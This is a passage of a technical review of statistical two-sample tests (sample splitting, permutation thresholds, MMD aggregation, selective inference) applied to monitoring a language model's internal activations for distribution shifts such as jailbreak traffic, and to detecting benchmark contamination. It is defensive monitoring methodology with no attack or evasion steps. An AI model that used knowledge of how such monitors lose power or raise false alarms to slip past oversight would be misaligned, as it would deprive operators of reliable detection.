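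Leman, Bozkurt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes*, deal with this instability by training several deep kernels and averaging them. Their test checks whether two treatments lead to the same distribution of outcomes when the treatments weren't assigned at random, so they also have to estimate who received which treatment and why. They split the data into three parts, for learning, choosing among saved versions of the kernel, and testing. In one task with simulated chest X-rays, power was 16% with a tuned Gaussian kernel and 93% with the deep one.

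Their false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and the measurements are consistent with that. Across fifteen tasks with images, text and graphs, the deep kernel's false-alarm rate ranged from 4.8% to 6.3% and averaged 5.4%, against a nominal 5%. This excess would be harmless for most monitors, but in an ordinary two-sample test, setting the threshold by shuffling would avoid it.

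### The price in power

Suppose that a detector, tested on the full sample, would produce a statistic whose expected value is three times its standard deviation. In other words, the signal-to-noise ratio is 3. If the statistic is approximately normal, a one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when it exceeds 1.645 standard deviations. The power is

Φ(3 − 1.645) = Φ(1.355) ≈ 91%.

With half the data, the ratio falls to 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, and the power becomes

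Φ(2.12 − 1.645) ≈ 68%.

The operator now misses about one difference in three instead of one in eleven.

This calculation applies to an average of scores, whose noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size. An MMD test of a small difference loses more power because its noise is roughly proportional to one over the sample size, so halving the data halves the ratio from 3 to 1.5. If the noise were normal, power would drop to about 44%.

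Splitting can still be worthwhile, because the detector with a ratio of 3 has to be trained before it can be used. An untrained kernel that uses all the data might have a ratio of 1, which gives 26% power. A trained detector tested on half the data has more power than the untrained kernel if its full-sample ratio would be more than √2 times as large, or about 41% higher. Whether training achieves this depends on the problem. In the path-based experiments on images of shoes, a kernel test that needed no split beat two of the four learned variants at every sample size.

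Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the power of their deep-kernel test and find that the best training set size grows roughly as N^(3/4), where N is the total number of observations. The share of data used for training therefore shrinks as N grows, roughly halving when N increases sixteenfold. The result assumes perfect optimisation and leaves the constant unknown, so an operator with 2,000 activations can't use it to calculate how many to train on.

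An operator can also avoid the split by using a test that doesn't learn from the data. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) builds its statistic from a fixed formula applied to all pairs of observations across the samples. This gives an exact false-alarm rate without setting any data aside, but the formula can't learn which features of the data matter.

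### Training on other data

A monitor usually has plenty of benign reference activations, but the monitored sample is small. It may be only the last few hundred prompts, and splitting it leaves too few for either training or testing. The conditioning proof suggests a solution, because G can contain any data independent of the test part.

In *Meta Two-Sample Testing*, Liu and colleagues assume that the operator has data from many related problems, each with two samples to tell apart. For a monitor, these could be old batches of traffic in different languages, or benign prompts paired with known jailbreaks. One of their algorithms uses the related problems to find good starting values for a deep kernel, so that it needs only a few training steps on the new problem. The other trains a separate kernel for each related problem, then uses a small part of the new data to choose a weighted average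 of these kernels. With twenty related problems, the new data have to determine only twenty weights instead of a whole network. Liu and colleagues found that the second algorithm works better when data are scarce, and that learning a kernel from the few new observations alone can fail entirely.

The false-alarm rate holds even if the related problems don't resemble the new one. But if they are irrelevant, the test has little power because the kernel is sensitive to the wrong differences. A probe trained on labelled attacks and then frozen is the extreme case of this approach. It leaves the whole monitored sample for the test, but it may miss attacks unlike those in its training data.

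### Using every activation in turn

*Cross-fitting* is meant to make the training data available for testing too. The operator divides the data into folds, trains a detector on all but one, scores the fold left out, and repeats until every activation has a score from a detector that wasn't trained on it. *Neural-network-powered new-physics searches by predictive goodness of fit* (2026) uses a cross-fitted neural witness to search for deviations from known physics. Its statistic measures how much better the witness predicts the left-out fold than the null model does. Overfitting lowers this statistic because a witness that has fitted noise predicts new data worse.

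Each fold on its own gives a valid test, but the folds' results depend on one another, because each fold helped to train the detectors that scored the others. The linear probe from the previous section shows how strong this dependence can be. Divide the data into halves A and B, and let z_A and z_B be their vectors of standardised differences in means. The probe trained on A and tested on B has the score

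(z_A · z_B) / ‖z_A‖,

while the probe trained on B and tested on A has the score

(z_A · z_B) / ‖z_B‖.

Under the null hypothesis, each score has a standard normal distribution. But with 4,096 independent coordinates, both lengths are close to 64, so the two scores are almost the same number. An operator who treats them as independent, adds them and divides by √2 will have a false-alarm rate of about 12% instead of 5%. A correct threshold restores the 5% rate, but the second score adds almost no information to the first. Cross-fitting helps more when the detectors learn a strong signal, because then the noise in each score comes mainly from its own test fold.

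Another option is to repeat the random split many times, which makes the result depend less on any one division. Each split gives a valid p-value, and the p-values are again dependent. Reporting the smallest without correction would be the same mistake as reporting the best of 32 layers. With a Bonferroni correction for ten splits, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.5% to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

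A less strict rule is to raise an alarm when the median p-value is at most α/2. This rule is valid because, under the null hypothesis, the share of p-values at or below α/2 is at most α/2 on average. The median can be that small only if this share is at least one half. By Markov's inequality, that happens with probability at most (α/2)/(1/2) = α, however the p-values depend on one another.

Combining splits requires a stricter threshold. In the earlier example with a ratio of 2.12, if all the splits agreed, the median rule would need a score of 1.96 and would have about 56% power, compared with 68% for a single split. Combining is worthwhile only when results vary enough between splits for the added stability to make up for this loss. It may well be worthwhile for a deep kernel whose power varies by 36 points between training runs.

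### How a split leaks

Everything so far rests on independence between the training part and the test part, and a random division of prompts doesn't ensure it.

Near-duplicate prompts can cause false alarms. Suppose that scripts send every prompt twice, a few seconds apart, so both copies end up in the same sample. The operator randomly splits 2,000 reference and 2,000 monitored activations into equal training and test sets. About half of the test activations then have a twin in the training set with the same label. A network that memorises its training data classifies all of these correctly and about half of the others, so its accuracy is about 75%, even though the reference and monitored traffic have the same distribution. The alarm threshold for 2,000 test activations is about 52%, so a false alarm is practically certain.

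Conversations have the same effect even without exact copies. Each turn of a chat includes the text of the earlier turns, so its activations resemble theirs, and a detector can learn to recognise the conversation. Splitting by token is worse, because vectors from a single prompt end up in both parts. Assigning whole conversations, or whole customers if their prompts follow a template, to one part or the other removes the leak. Activations within the test part are still dependent, which needs a separate correction.

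Preprocessing can also leak information from the held-out data. If the operator centres all activations on the mean of the full reference sample, the held-out reference activations influence the detector but the held-out monitored activations don't. Centring on the mean of the training part avoids this.

Choices made after seeing a test result can also undermine the guarantee. An operator who finds no difference at layer 16, tries layer 20 on the same test part and raises an alarm has run two tests and reported one. The same problem arises if the operator changes the learning rate, the pooling rule or the random seed of the split after seeing a result. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that model selection inside the training part is unrestricted, so an operator can compare all 32 layers there, for example by cross-validation, and take only the best one to the test part. None of the four variants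 of the path-based test was best on every task, so users have to pick one in advance or correct for trying several.

A held-out set can also gradually become less reliable as a research field reuses it. Computer-vision researchers spent years developing models against the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. When other researchers collected a new test set, CIFAR-10.1, the models did noticeably worse on it. The drop was surprisingly consistent across models, which made overfitting to the old test set a less likely explanation. Liu and colleagues trained their deep kernel on 1,000 images from each set and tested it on 1,031 others. It detected a difference in 74% of runs, compared with 45% for a test based on classifier accuracy, which suggests that the new images differ from the old ones.

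## When does shuffling the labels give a learned detector a valid threshold?

Shuffling the labels can calibrate a learned detector without setting any activations aside. The false-alarm guarantee holds as long as the operator treats the real and shuffled labels identically, including in any training that uses labels.

### The permutation test

Suppose an operator has n reference activations and m monitored ones, and a label on each records which sample it came from. The operator computes the test statistic T₀ with the real labels, then shuffles the labels at random B times and recomputes the statistic each time, which gives T₁, …, T_B. The p-value is

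p = (1 + number of shuffled statistics at least as large as T₀) / (1 + B).

With very few observations, the operator can try every labelling instead of drawing random ones. In the toy example with 0 and 1 as the reference sample and 2 and 3 as the monitored sample, the estimated squared MMD was about 0.77. There are six ways to label two of the four numbers as reference. Swapping the two samples doesn't change the estimate, so each value occurs twice: 0.77 for {0, 1} against {2, 3}, −0.12 for {0, 3} against {1, 2}, and −0.65 for {0, 2} against {1, 3}. Two of the six labellings reach 0.77, so the p-value is 2/6, or 33%. Samples this small can never trigger an alarm at the 5% level. With four observations in each sample, there are 70 labellings, and the p-value can be as low as 2/70, or about 2.9%.

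The test is valid because the activations are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. All n + m of them are independent draws from one distribution, so every order is equally likely. Given the pooled activations without their labels, every way of assigning n reference labels and m monitored labels is therefore equally likely to be the real one. Each shuffle is drawn uniformly from this same set of labellings, independently of the real one. The real labelling and the B shuffled ones are thus B + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so T₀ is no more likely to be large than the statistic from any shuffle.

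It remains to count. Let k be α(B + 1), rounded down. The p-value is at most α only if at most k of the B + 1 statistics, including T₀ itself, are at least as large as T₀. In any list of numbers, at most k entries can have this property, because the lowest entry that has it lies at or below all the others that do. Since T₀ is equally likely to be any entry in the list,

P(p ≤ α | H₀) ≤ k/(B + 1) ≤ α.

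This holds for any sample size and any number of shuffles. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, point out that tests with a limited number of random shuffles are exact, although people tend to regard them as approximations. But an alarm at the 5% level needs at least 19 shuffles, and one at the 1% level at least 99.

The 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling, and leaving it out raises the false-alarm rate. With 100 shuffles and a 1% level, an operator who divides the count by B raises an alarm when at most one shuffled statistic reaches T₀. This happens with probability 2/101, about twice the 1% level. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) traces the exact formula back to early papers on the subject and finds that even recent reviews omit it. Dividing by B can also produce a p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant after a Bonferroni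 correction for any number of tests.

### Which parts of a detector can stay frozen

The proof allows T to be any function of the activations and their labels, even one that trains a neural network, but it must be the same function for every labelling. The operator can train the detector once and keep it frozen if retraining after a shuffle would produce the same detector. Otherwise, freezing it gives the real labels an advantage over the shuffled ones.

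| What the operator fits | During the shuffles | False-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel or probe, with the labels, on all the data | Frozen | Lost |
| Kernel or probe, with the labels, on all the data | Retrained every time | Holds |
| Principal components or median bandwidth, on the pool without labels | Frozen | Holds |
| Feature map, on the reference sample alone | Frozen | Lost |
| Feature map, on separate data | Frozen | Holds |

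A linear probe that finds the best direction among d independent coordinates scores ‖z‖ with the real labels, where z is the vector of standardised differences in means. If the operator freezes this direction and shuffles the labels, each shuffle produces new differences that are almost unrelated to the old ones, so with large samples the shuffled scores roughly follow a standard normal distribution. Their 95th percentile is about 1.645, the same as the textbook threshold, so shuffling corrects nothing. With six dimensions the false-alarm rate is still 84%, and with 4,096 the real labels give a score of about 64, while the shuffled scores rarely exceed 3.

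If the operator finds the best direction again after every shuffle, the shuffled scores are also about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The real score is then one of B + 1 equally overfitted scores, so the proof applies.

The test may still have little power. In 4,096 dimensions, it needs a true difference in means of about 12 standard errors to have a 50% chance of raising an alarm, while a probe that already pointed in the right direction would need 1.645. A more flexible detector can have no power at all. The probe that separates 2,000 activations perfectly does so for every labelling, so every shuffled accuracy equals the real one and the p-value is always 1. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, warn that a neural network can likewise memorise the whole sample for each shuffle.

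For flexible detectors, a better statistic is accuracy on activations left out of training. *The Classification Permutation Test* (2016) holds out the same number of observations from each sample, trains a classifier on the rest and measures its accuracy on the held-out ones. The operator repeats the holdout, training and scoring for every shuffle. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) compares this with ordinary sample splitting, which keeps one classifier and shuffles only the held-out labels. Both methods are valid. The paper favors retraining because that tests whether *any* classifier can learn to beat chance, but it predicts only minor differences in practice.

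For each shuffle, the operator has to repeat every choice that depends on the labels, including the layer, the learning rate and when to stop training. An operator who wants the best of 32 layers can use the highest score over all the layers as the statistic and take that maximum again for each shuffle. If the layers always agree, the threshold is the same as for one layer, and if they are independent, it is close to the Bonferroni threshold. The operator doesn't need to know how strongly the layers are correlated, because shuffling whole activations preserves the correlation.

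### Feature maps that never see the labels

Principal component analysis fitted to the pooled activations doesn't use the labels, so it gives the same directions after every shuffle. Refitting it after each shuffle would be valid, so fitting it once is valid too. The same is true of a kernel bandwidth set to the median distance between pairs of pooled activations. For example, the distances between the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and their median is 1.5 however the numbers are labelled.

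Biggs and colleagues describe this argument as the first formal justification of the median bandwidth, which researchers had used for years. They extend it to autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input, and to other ways of learning features without labels. An operator can therefore train a large network this way on all the activations and still get an exact false-alarm rate.

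The labels can leak into such a network by accident. If the training program reads the reference activations before the monitored ones, the network depends on the order, and therefore on the labels. Putting the pool in random order before training prevents this. Choosing the network that best separates the two samples from several candidates also makes the result depend on the labels.

Fitting the map to the reference sample alone can make the shuffled threshold invalid, because it treats the two samples differently even though the monitored activations have no influence on the map. Suppose the operator computes principal components from 1,000 reference activations with 4,096 independent coordinates of mean zero and variance 1, keeps all 1,000 components, and scores each activation by its squared reconstruction error. The reference errors are exactly zero, because the components span every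 activation used to fit them. A new benign activation has an average error of 4,096 − 1,000 = 3,096. If the operator freezes the map and shuffles the labels, each shuffled sample mixes zeros with large errors, and no shuffle is likely to produce a gap close to the one between the original samples. The Gaussian detector that gave its own fitted activations unusually low Mahalanobis distances would fail in the same way.

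The operator can repair this in three ways. They can refit the map after each shuffle, using whichever activations then carry the reference label. They can fit it to the pool, so that both samples benefit equally. Or they can fit it to older benign activations that the test doesn't otherwise use, which is usually easiest for a monitor with a long record of ordinary traffic.

Medical researchers also use the last approach. In *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) compare groups of brain scans using a network trained on a different collection of scans to predict age. They compute each scan's features once and shuffle only the group labels.

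### The cost of retraining

If training a detector takes ten minutes, retraining it for each of 999 shuffles takes almost seven days. According to Biggs and colleagues, Liu and colleagues considered retraining their deep kernel for every shuffle but dismissed this as computationally infeasible.

*Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) addresses the same computational burden in a related kind of test. One of its remedies is to stop early, drawing only as many shuffles as the decision needs. The simplest version leaves the guarantee unchanged. With 999 shuffles and a 1% level, an alarm requires that at most nine shuffled statistics reach T₀. Once ten have reached it, no alarm is possible and the operator can stop. When nothing has changed, this takes about 56 shuffles on average instead of 999. Raising an alarm still takes all 999, which may be acceptable if alarms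 are rare.

The operator can also do most of the training before shuffling the labels. They train a network on the pool without labels, freeze it, and retrain only a small probe on its features for each shuffle.

The other remedy in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* applies to *linear smoothers*, methods whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights, is one of them. Let the rows of X be the training activations and let y contain their labels, coded as +1 and −1. The fitted weights are

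w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ y,

and the prediction for an activation x is xᵀw. Everything in front of y depends only on the activations, so the operator can compute it once and store it. Refitting the probe after a shuffle then takes a single multiplication of a matrix by a vector. Logistic regression doesn't allow this shortcut because its predictions aren't linear in the labels.

### Searching the residual stream for memorised test questions

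*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applies the shortcut to benchmark contamination, which happens when a model's training data include the benchmark's questions. The study compares suspect questions with reference questions that the model is believed not to have seen. It trains ridge probes that use the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, to tell the two sets apart. The probes use activations recorded before the answer appears, because otherwise they could separate the sets by how well the model knows the answers.

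Braun cross-fits the probes. For each layer, a matrix Π holds all the weights that turn labels into predictions:

û = Πy.

The entry of Π for two questions in the same fold is zero, so no question helps to predict its own label. For shuffled labels y′, the product Πy′ gives exactly the predictions of a probe refitted to y′, provided that Π does not depend on the labels. This condition holds when the penalty λ is fixed. Braun chooses λ on an inner split of the training folds. If that choice uses the labels, an exact test has to repeat it for every shuffle.

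With 1,000 questions in each set and activations of 2,048 numbers, building the matrix took 6.51 seconds and each shuffle took 1.19 milliseconds. A run with 2,000 shuffles therefore takes about 9 seconds in all. Braun estimates that refitting the probes separately would take 1.9 hours.

The test statistic is a weighted sum of the probes' accuracies across layers,

T = Σ w_ℓ BA_ℓ,

where BA_ℓ is the average of the accuracies on the two sets at layer ℓ. The weights w_ℓ add up to zero, so T measures how accuracy changes with depth and ignores its overall level. Braun first tried a simpler statistic, the best layer's accuracy minus that of a control classifier that sees only features of the text. In simulations without contamination, its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 99% as the number of control features grew from 96 to 1,200. The simulated sets differed slightly as texts, so their labels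 weren't exchangeable and shuffling offered no protection. With the weighted sum, the rate stayed at or below 2.5%.

Braun also tested a bootstrap, which resamples the questions but keeps the fitted probe. At a nominal 5%, the bootstrap raised false alarms in 3.0 to 8.7% of simulations, compared with 2.0 to 2.5% for shuffling with refitted probes. The bootstrap's excess over 5% is small compared with the failures described earlier, probably because the frozen probes score questions left out of their training. Braun reports only 40 to 60 simulations per setting, so each rate could easily be off by three percentage points.

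On real models, accuracy also changes with depth for reasons unrelated to memory. Braun estimates this effect by splitting the reference questions into two groups that differ in some surface feature, then subtracts the resulting accuracies:

T_adj = Σ w_ℓ (BA_ℓ − BA_ℓ^placebo).

The first trials used two small open Pythia models. Four comparisons of their training text with held-out text from the same sources gave p-values between 0.94 and 1.00. On WikiMIA, a dataset that separates older Wikipedia text from newer text, a classifier with no access to the model reached 86% accuracy. Braun gives no verdict there because the labels are clearly not exchangeable.

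The most informative trials used models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Those researchers picked the questions at random from a larger file, so the questions they left out were an ideal reference sample.

| Copies of each question in training | Text given to the probe | p-value, baseline treated as exact | p-value, with the baseline's uncertainty |
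|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |

One p-value looks significant, but it comes from the model that had seen fewer copies. Braun recomputed the baseline with eight random splits and found that its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled statistics. None of the four results is significant once this uncertainty is included. The probes failed to detect contamination that was certainly present, so a negative result from this method is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean.

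Subtracting the baseline also means that the permutation proof no longer covers the test. Subtracting one fixed number from the real statistic and from every shuffled one would leave the p-value unchanged. According to Braun, the value of 0.0075 came entirely from the subtraction, so the real statistic must have received a correction that the shuffled ones didn't. Braun's wider null hypothesis also allows the two sets to differ as texts, and shuffling the labels can't reproduce that difference.

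An operator who wants to tolerate small differences can test the null hypothesis that two distributions lie within some distance ε of each other. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out that the labels are no longer exchangeable under this null, which makes the permutation threshold invalid. They instead use a threshold based on a large-sample normal approximation. Dependence can break exchangeability even when the distributions are identical, for example when several activations come from one conversation and the operator doesn't shuffle whole conversations.

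### Combining many kernels on the full sample

Ridge probes take little compute to refit because a formula gives their weights directly. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE similarly avoid training a kernel. Both start from a list of kernels, typically with a range of bandwidths, and use every activation both to determine which kernels matter and to run the test.

MMDAgg, introduced in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021), gives each kernel k a weight w_k, with the weights adding up to 1. It raises an alarm if

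MMD²_k > q_k(1 − u·w_k) for at least one kernel k,

where q_k(1 − a) is the threshold that a share a of the shuffled estimates for that kernel exceed. Setting u = α would be a Bonferroni correction. MMDAgg instead uses a second set of shuffles to find the largest u for which at most a share α of them would trigger an alarm. If ten equally weighted kernels always agreed, each could run at the full 5% level, whereas Bonferroni would allow only 0.5%.

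MMD-FUSE combines the kernels into a single statistic. For r kernels with equal weights, it is

FUSE = (1/λ) · log[ (1/r) · Σ_k exp(λ · MMD²_k / √N_k) ].

N_k is the sum of the squared kernel values over all pairs in the pool, divided by n(n − 1). It puts the kernels on a common scale. Because it doesn't depend on the labels, the operator computes it only once. The number λ, unrelated to the ridge penalty, controls how strongly the largest values dominate. Biggs and colleagues set it to √(n(n − 1)), or roughly n.

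The formula is a *soft maximum*, which always lies between the largest scaled MMD² and that value minus log(r)/λ. Suppose there are two kernels, and λ times the scaled MMD² is 4 for one and 0 for the other. Then λ times the fused statistic is log[(e⁴ + 1)/2], about 3.3. If both kernels had a value of 4, it would be 4. A plain maximum would be 4 in both cases, whether or not the kernels agree.

MMD-FUSE learns from the labels by giving more influence to kernels that separate the samples well. It remains valid because the operator recomputes the whole formula for every shuffle, but the list of kernels has to stay the same across shuffles. Biggs and colleagues use Gaussian and Laplace kernels, with bandwidths ranging from half the 5th percentile of the pairwise distances in the pool to twice the 95th. In their experience, ten bandwidths are enough. Their theory guarantees that the test will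 detect a large enough difference in MMD². The size required includes a term of at most log r, where r is the number of kernels, so going from 20 kernels to 400 only raises the limit on that term from about 3 to 6.

Choosing the weights needs the same care as choosing the kernels, because an operator who tries several sets of weights on the real labels and keeps the most significant result has trained a detector and frozen it. In *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing*, Terada, Ogio and colleagues (2025) added kernels from quantum computing to the classical ones. With equal weights, the fused test performed much like the classical kernels alone, and its power improved only after they adjusted the weights. They leave open how to choose the weights systematically.

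The best evidence of the methods' power comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the old and new sets of test images. Biggs and colleagues report the following power at the 5% level over 1,000 repetitions.

| Test | Images per set used for the final test | Power |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-FUSE | 2,021 | 93.7% |
| MMDAgg | 2,021 | 88.3% |
| Deep kernel with sample splitting | 1,021 | 74.4% |
| One kernel with median bandwidth | 2,021 | 67.8% |
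| Classifier accuracy with sample splitting | 1,021 | 45.2% |

Much of the advantage seems to come from avoiding the split, since a single untrained kernel that uses all the images does nearly as well as a deep network with only half of them left for testing.

Other papers have built on both methods. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines the kernels, accounting for their correlations, and reports more power than MMDAgg against a range of differences. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) extends aggregation from kernels to different measures of distance between distributions. No measure tested was best on every problem, but in most cases at least one did well.

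For activations, the main weakness is the fixed list of kernels. Gaussian kernels weight every coordinate equally whatever their bandwidth, so a few unusual directions among 4,096 may barely change the distances. Features learned from the pool help only if they retain the difference between the samples. Principal components keep the directions with the most variation, so they can easily discard the trace of a rare attack. In the experiments of Biggs and colleagues on photographs of galaxies, the deep kernel overtook both MMD-FUSE and MMDAgg as the number of images grew, because the benefit of training on the labels came to outweigh the loss from splitting the data.

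## Can selective inference correct for a kernel chosen on the test data?

Selective inference can correct for the choice if the kernels come from a fixed list and their scores are approximately normal. The operator uses the full sample both to choose a kernel and to run the test, then computes the p-value from the distribution of the chosen kernel's score, given that this kernel was chosen. No known method can calculate that distribution for a deep kernel trained by gradient descent.

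### The larger of two scores

In the earlier example, an operator used the higher of two independent, standard normal scores. Suppose the scores come from two kernels, and call the losing one v. Once the operator knows v and which kernel won, the selection reveals only one more thing about the winning score t, which is that it exceeds v. Its distribution is therefore a *truncated normal*, a normal distribution with the part below v cut off and the rest scaled up to a total probability of 1. The p-value is

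p = (1 − Φ(t)) / (1 − Φ(v)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The threshold depends on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's score v | Threshold for the winner at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 3.05 |

The false-alarm probability is exactly 5% for every v, so it is also 5% on average. The cutoff of 2.41 is the same as in the example from Fithian and colleagues because the truncation is the same.

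Conditioning on the runner-up's score can greatly reduce power. The earlier fixed threshold of about 1.95 gives the same false-alarm rate without using that score. If a real difference raises one kernel's average score to 3 and leaves the other at 0, the fixed threshold has 86% power and the conditional one has 81%. If the difference raises both averages to 3, their power is 98% and 51%, respectively. A high runner-up score is itself evidence of a difference, but the conditional test uses it only to raise the threshold for the winner.

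Kernels computed on the same activations are usually correlated, which changes the truncation point. Let ρ be the correlation, and split the runner-up's score into ρt and a remainder r that is independent of the winner's score t. The winner stays ahead as long as t ≥ ρt + r, so the truncation point is r/(1 − ρ). With scores of 2.3 and 1.0, the p-value is 6.8% if the kernels are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the remainder is −0.15, the truncation point is −0.3 and the p-value is 1.7%. Kübler and colleagues give the formula for any number of kernels, which computes a truncation point for each losing kernel and uses the highest. The formula follows from the *polyhedral lemma*, which covers normal data and any choice that linear inequalities can describe.

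### An estimate of MMD with a normal distribution

The usual estimate of squared MMD averages over all pairs of observations and isn't normal under the null hypothesis. Kübler and colleagues therefore use a *linear-time* estimate. They divide the data into groups of four, each with two reference observations x and x′ and two monitored observations y and y′, and compute

h = k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y)

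for each group. The estimate is the average of h. In the toy example with 0 and 1 as the reference sample and 2 and 3 as the monitored one, there is a single group, and h is 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.011 − 0.607, or about 0.60. The usual estimate was 0.77 because it also used the similarities between 0 and 2 and between 1 and 3.

Each observation belongs to only one group, so the values of h are independent and the central limit theorem applies. If the operator computes h for several kernels on the same groups, the averages are jointly normal in large samples, and the operator can estimate their covariance matrix Σ from those values.

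However, the linear-time estimate is much noisier than the usual one. With m observations in each sample, it averages m/2 values of h, while the usual estimate averages m(m − 1)/2. These values are uncorrelated under the null hypothesis, so the linear-time estimate's standard deviation is √(m − 1) times as large, or about 32 times for a batch of 1,000 activations. Kübler and colleagues recommend the linear-time estimate for very large samples, where computing all pairs would take too long.

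### The best combination of several kernels

An operator may want to combine kernels instead of picking one. Let τ be the vector of d linear-time estimates, each multiplied by the square root of the number of groups. A combination with weights β has the score

T(β) = βᵀτ / √(βᵀΣβ).

Maximising over all β gives the Wald test, with the chi distribution described earlier. But some of these β could be best only if a squared MMD were negative, which is impossible. The most powerful weights β are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the vector of true means, so Σβ is proportional to μ and has no negative entries. Kübler and colleagues therefore search only among β for which Σβ has no negative entries, and call the result the one-sided test (OST).

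The best weights under this constraint have no formula, but standard software for quadratic optimisation finds them quickly. There are infinitely many possible weight vectors, and each has zero probability of being selected. The test therefore conditions on the *active set*, which is the set of entries of Σβ that are above zero. With six kernels, there are 63 possible active sets.

If at least two entries are active, the winning score is the length of an l-dimensional standard normal vector, where l is the number of active entries. The active set depends only on the vector's direction and on other quantities that are independent of its length. Conditional on the active set, the length therefore still has a chi distribution with l degrees of freedom. If only one entry is active, the score has a truncated normal distribution, as in the example with two kernels.

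The table applies three tests to two independent kernels, with the score first and the 5% threshold second.

| Scores of the two kernels | Larger score, given the runner-up | Wald test | One-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 and −1.0 | 2.20 against 1.73, alarm | 2.42 against 2.45, no alarm | 2.20 against 1.73, alarm |
| 2.0 and 1.5 | 2.00 against 2.71, no alarm | 2.50 against 2.45, alarm | 2.50 against 2.45, alarm |

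The one-sided test ignores a kernel with a negative score and combines two kernels that both indicate a difference. Its advantage over the Wald test grows with the number of kernels. With six kernels, the Wald threshold is always 3.55, while the one-sided threshold is 2.45 if only two entries are active.

### What the experiments found

Kübler and colleagues used three datasets. One compares two normal distributions with different variances. Another compares images of all ten handwritten digits, reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, with images of odd digits only. The last compares two mixtures of nine Gaussian clusters that differ only in the direction their clusters are stretched.

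The experiments used one, two and six kernels on each dataset. The single kernel was a Gaussian with the median bandwidth. The pair added a linear kernel, and the set of six added more Gaussians, with bandwidths from a quarter of the median to four times the median. Each setting had 5,000 trials at the 5% level. The experiments compared the one-sided test with the Wald test, with several sample splits, and with an uncorrected baseline that chose the weights and ran the test on the same data.

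When both samples came from the same distribution, every method except the uncorrected baseline kept its false-alarm rate at 5%, even for fairly small samples. In all nine settings where the distributions differed, the one-sided test was at least as powerful as the Wald test and every split.

The results also show how hard it is to choose a split in advance, because the best share of data for learning depended on the problem. With one kernel there is nothing to learn, so every observation used for learning lowers the power. With six kernels, 10% of the data was too little for learning and 80% was too much.

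A further experiment used two symmetric distributions with the same variance and polynomial kernels of increasing order, of which only the fourth detects a difference. With up to three kernels, the valid tests raised an alarm 5% of the time, as they would on identical distributions. Adding the fourth kernel raised their power, and adding a fifth, which added only noise, lowered it. Selective inference controls the false-alarm rate even with a long list of kernels, but useless kernels still reduce power.

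When one kernel was picked from the list instead of combining them, selective inference that conditioned on the runner-up sometimes had less power than a split that used 10% of the data for learning. The loss of power with two strong kernels in the earlier example may explain this.

The split tests in these experiments also used linear-time estimates. The results therefore show that selective inference makes better use of these estimates than splitting does, but the experiments don't compare it with tests that use all pairs. An operator with a thousand activations would probably do better with an all-pairs test such as MMDAgg or MMD-FUSE.

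All the thresholds rely on the normal approximation, and the sample size it needs depends on the data and the kernels. Kübler and colleagues suggest checking the approximation by merging the two samples, randomly splitting them again many times, and counting how often the test raises an alarm. A rate well above 5% means the approximation isn't reliable.

### Why a deep kernel is out of reach

The learned kernels with the best results on images use the all-pairs estimate, which isn't normally distributed when nothing has changed. Under this null hypothesis, fixing one pair (x, y) and averaging h over all possible partners gives zero for every pair. The part of the estimate that would usually produce a bell curve is therefore missing, and the rest is made up of squared normal variables. With a linear kernel on a single number, the estimate is proportional to Z² − 1, where Z is standard normal.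 Z² − 1 never falls below −1 but has a long right tail, and its 5% threshold is about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution.

Conditioning on the selection is an even bigger obstacle. When an operator picks a kernel from a list, the selection event is that the winner scored at least as high as every other kernel, which can be written as a short list of inequalities. For a deep kernel, the selection event is that thousands of gradient steps on these activations produced these exact weights. To condition on that, the operator would have to know which other datasets lead to the same weights, and no simple set of inequalities describes them. Kübler and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to tests that aren't built from a fixed set of jointly normal statistics.

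An operator could train a network on other data, freeze it, and use a few of its features as the fixed list of kernels. Selective inference would then correct for the choice among those features, but not for the training.

### Choosing features and learning several kernels

Selective inference can also show where two samples differ. Yamada, Umezu and colleagues (2016), in *Post Selection Inference with Kernels*, pick the k of d features that depend most strongly on a label and compute a selective p-value for each. If the label records which sample an activation came from, the selected features are the coordinates that best separate the samples. The method measures dependence with a kernel statistic, averaged over blocks of five or ten observations so that it is approximately normal. The selection event is that each chosen feature scored at least as high as each rejected one, which gives k(d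 − k) linear inequalities.

Yamada and colleagues select 10 features in their experiments. Selecting 10 of 4,096 coordinates would produce 40,860 inequalities, which a computer can handle easily. Estimating the covariance matrix is harder. They set aside a third of the data for it, so an operator with 3,000 activations and blocks of ten would have 100 blocks to estimate the covariances of 4,096 scores from. Their estimator is designed for high dimensions, but it needs assumptions about the structure of the covariance.

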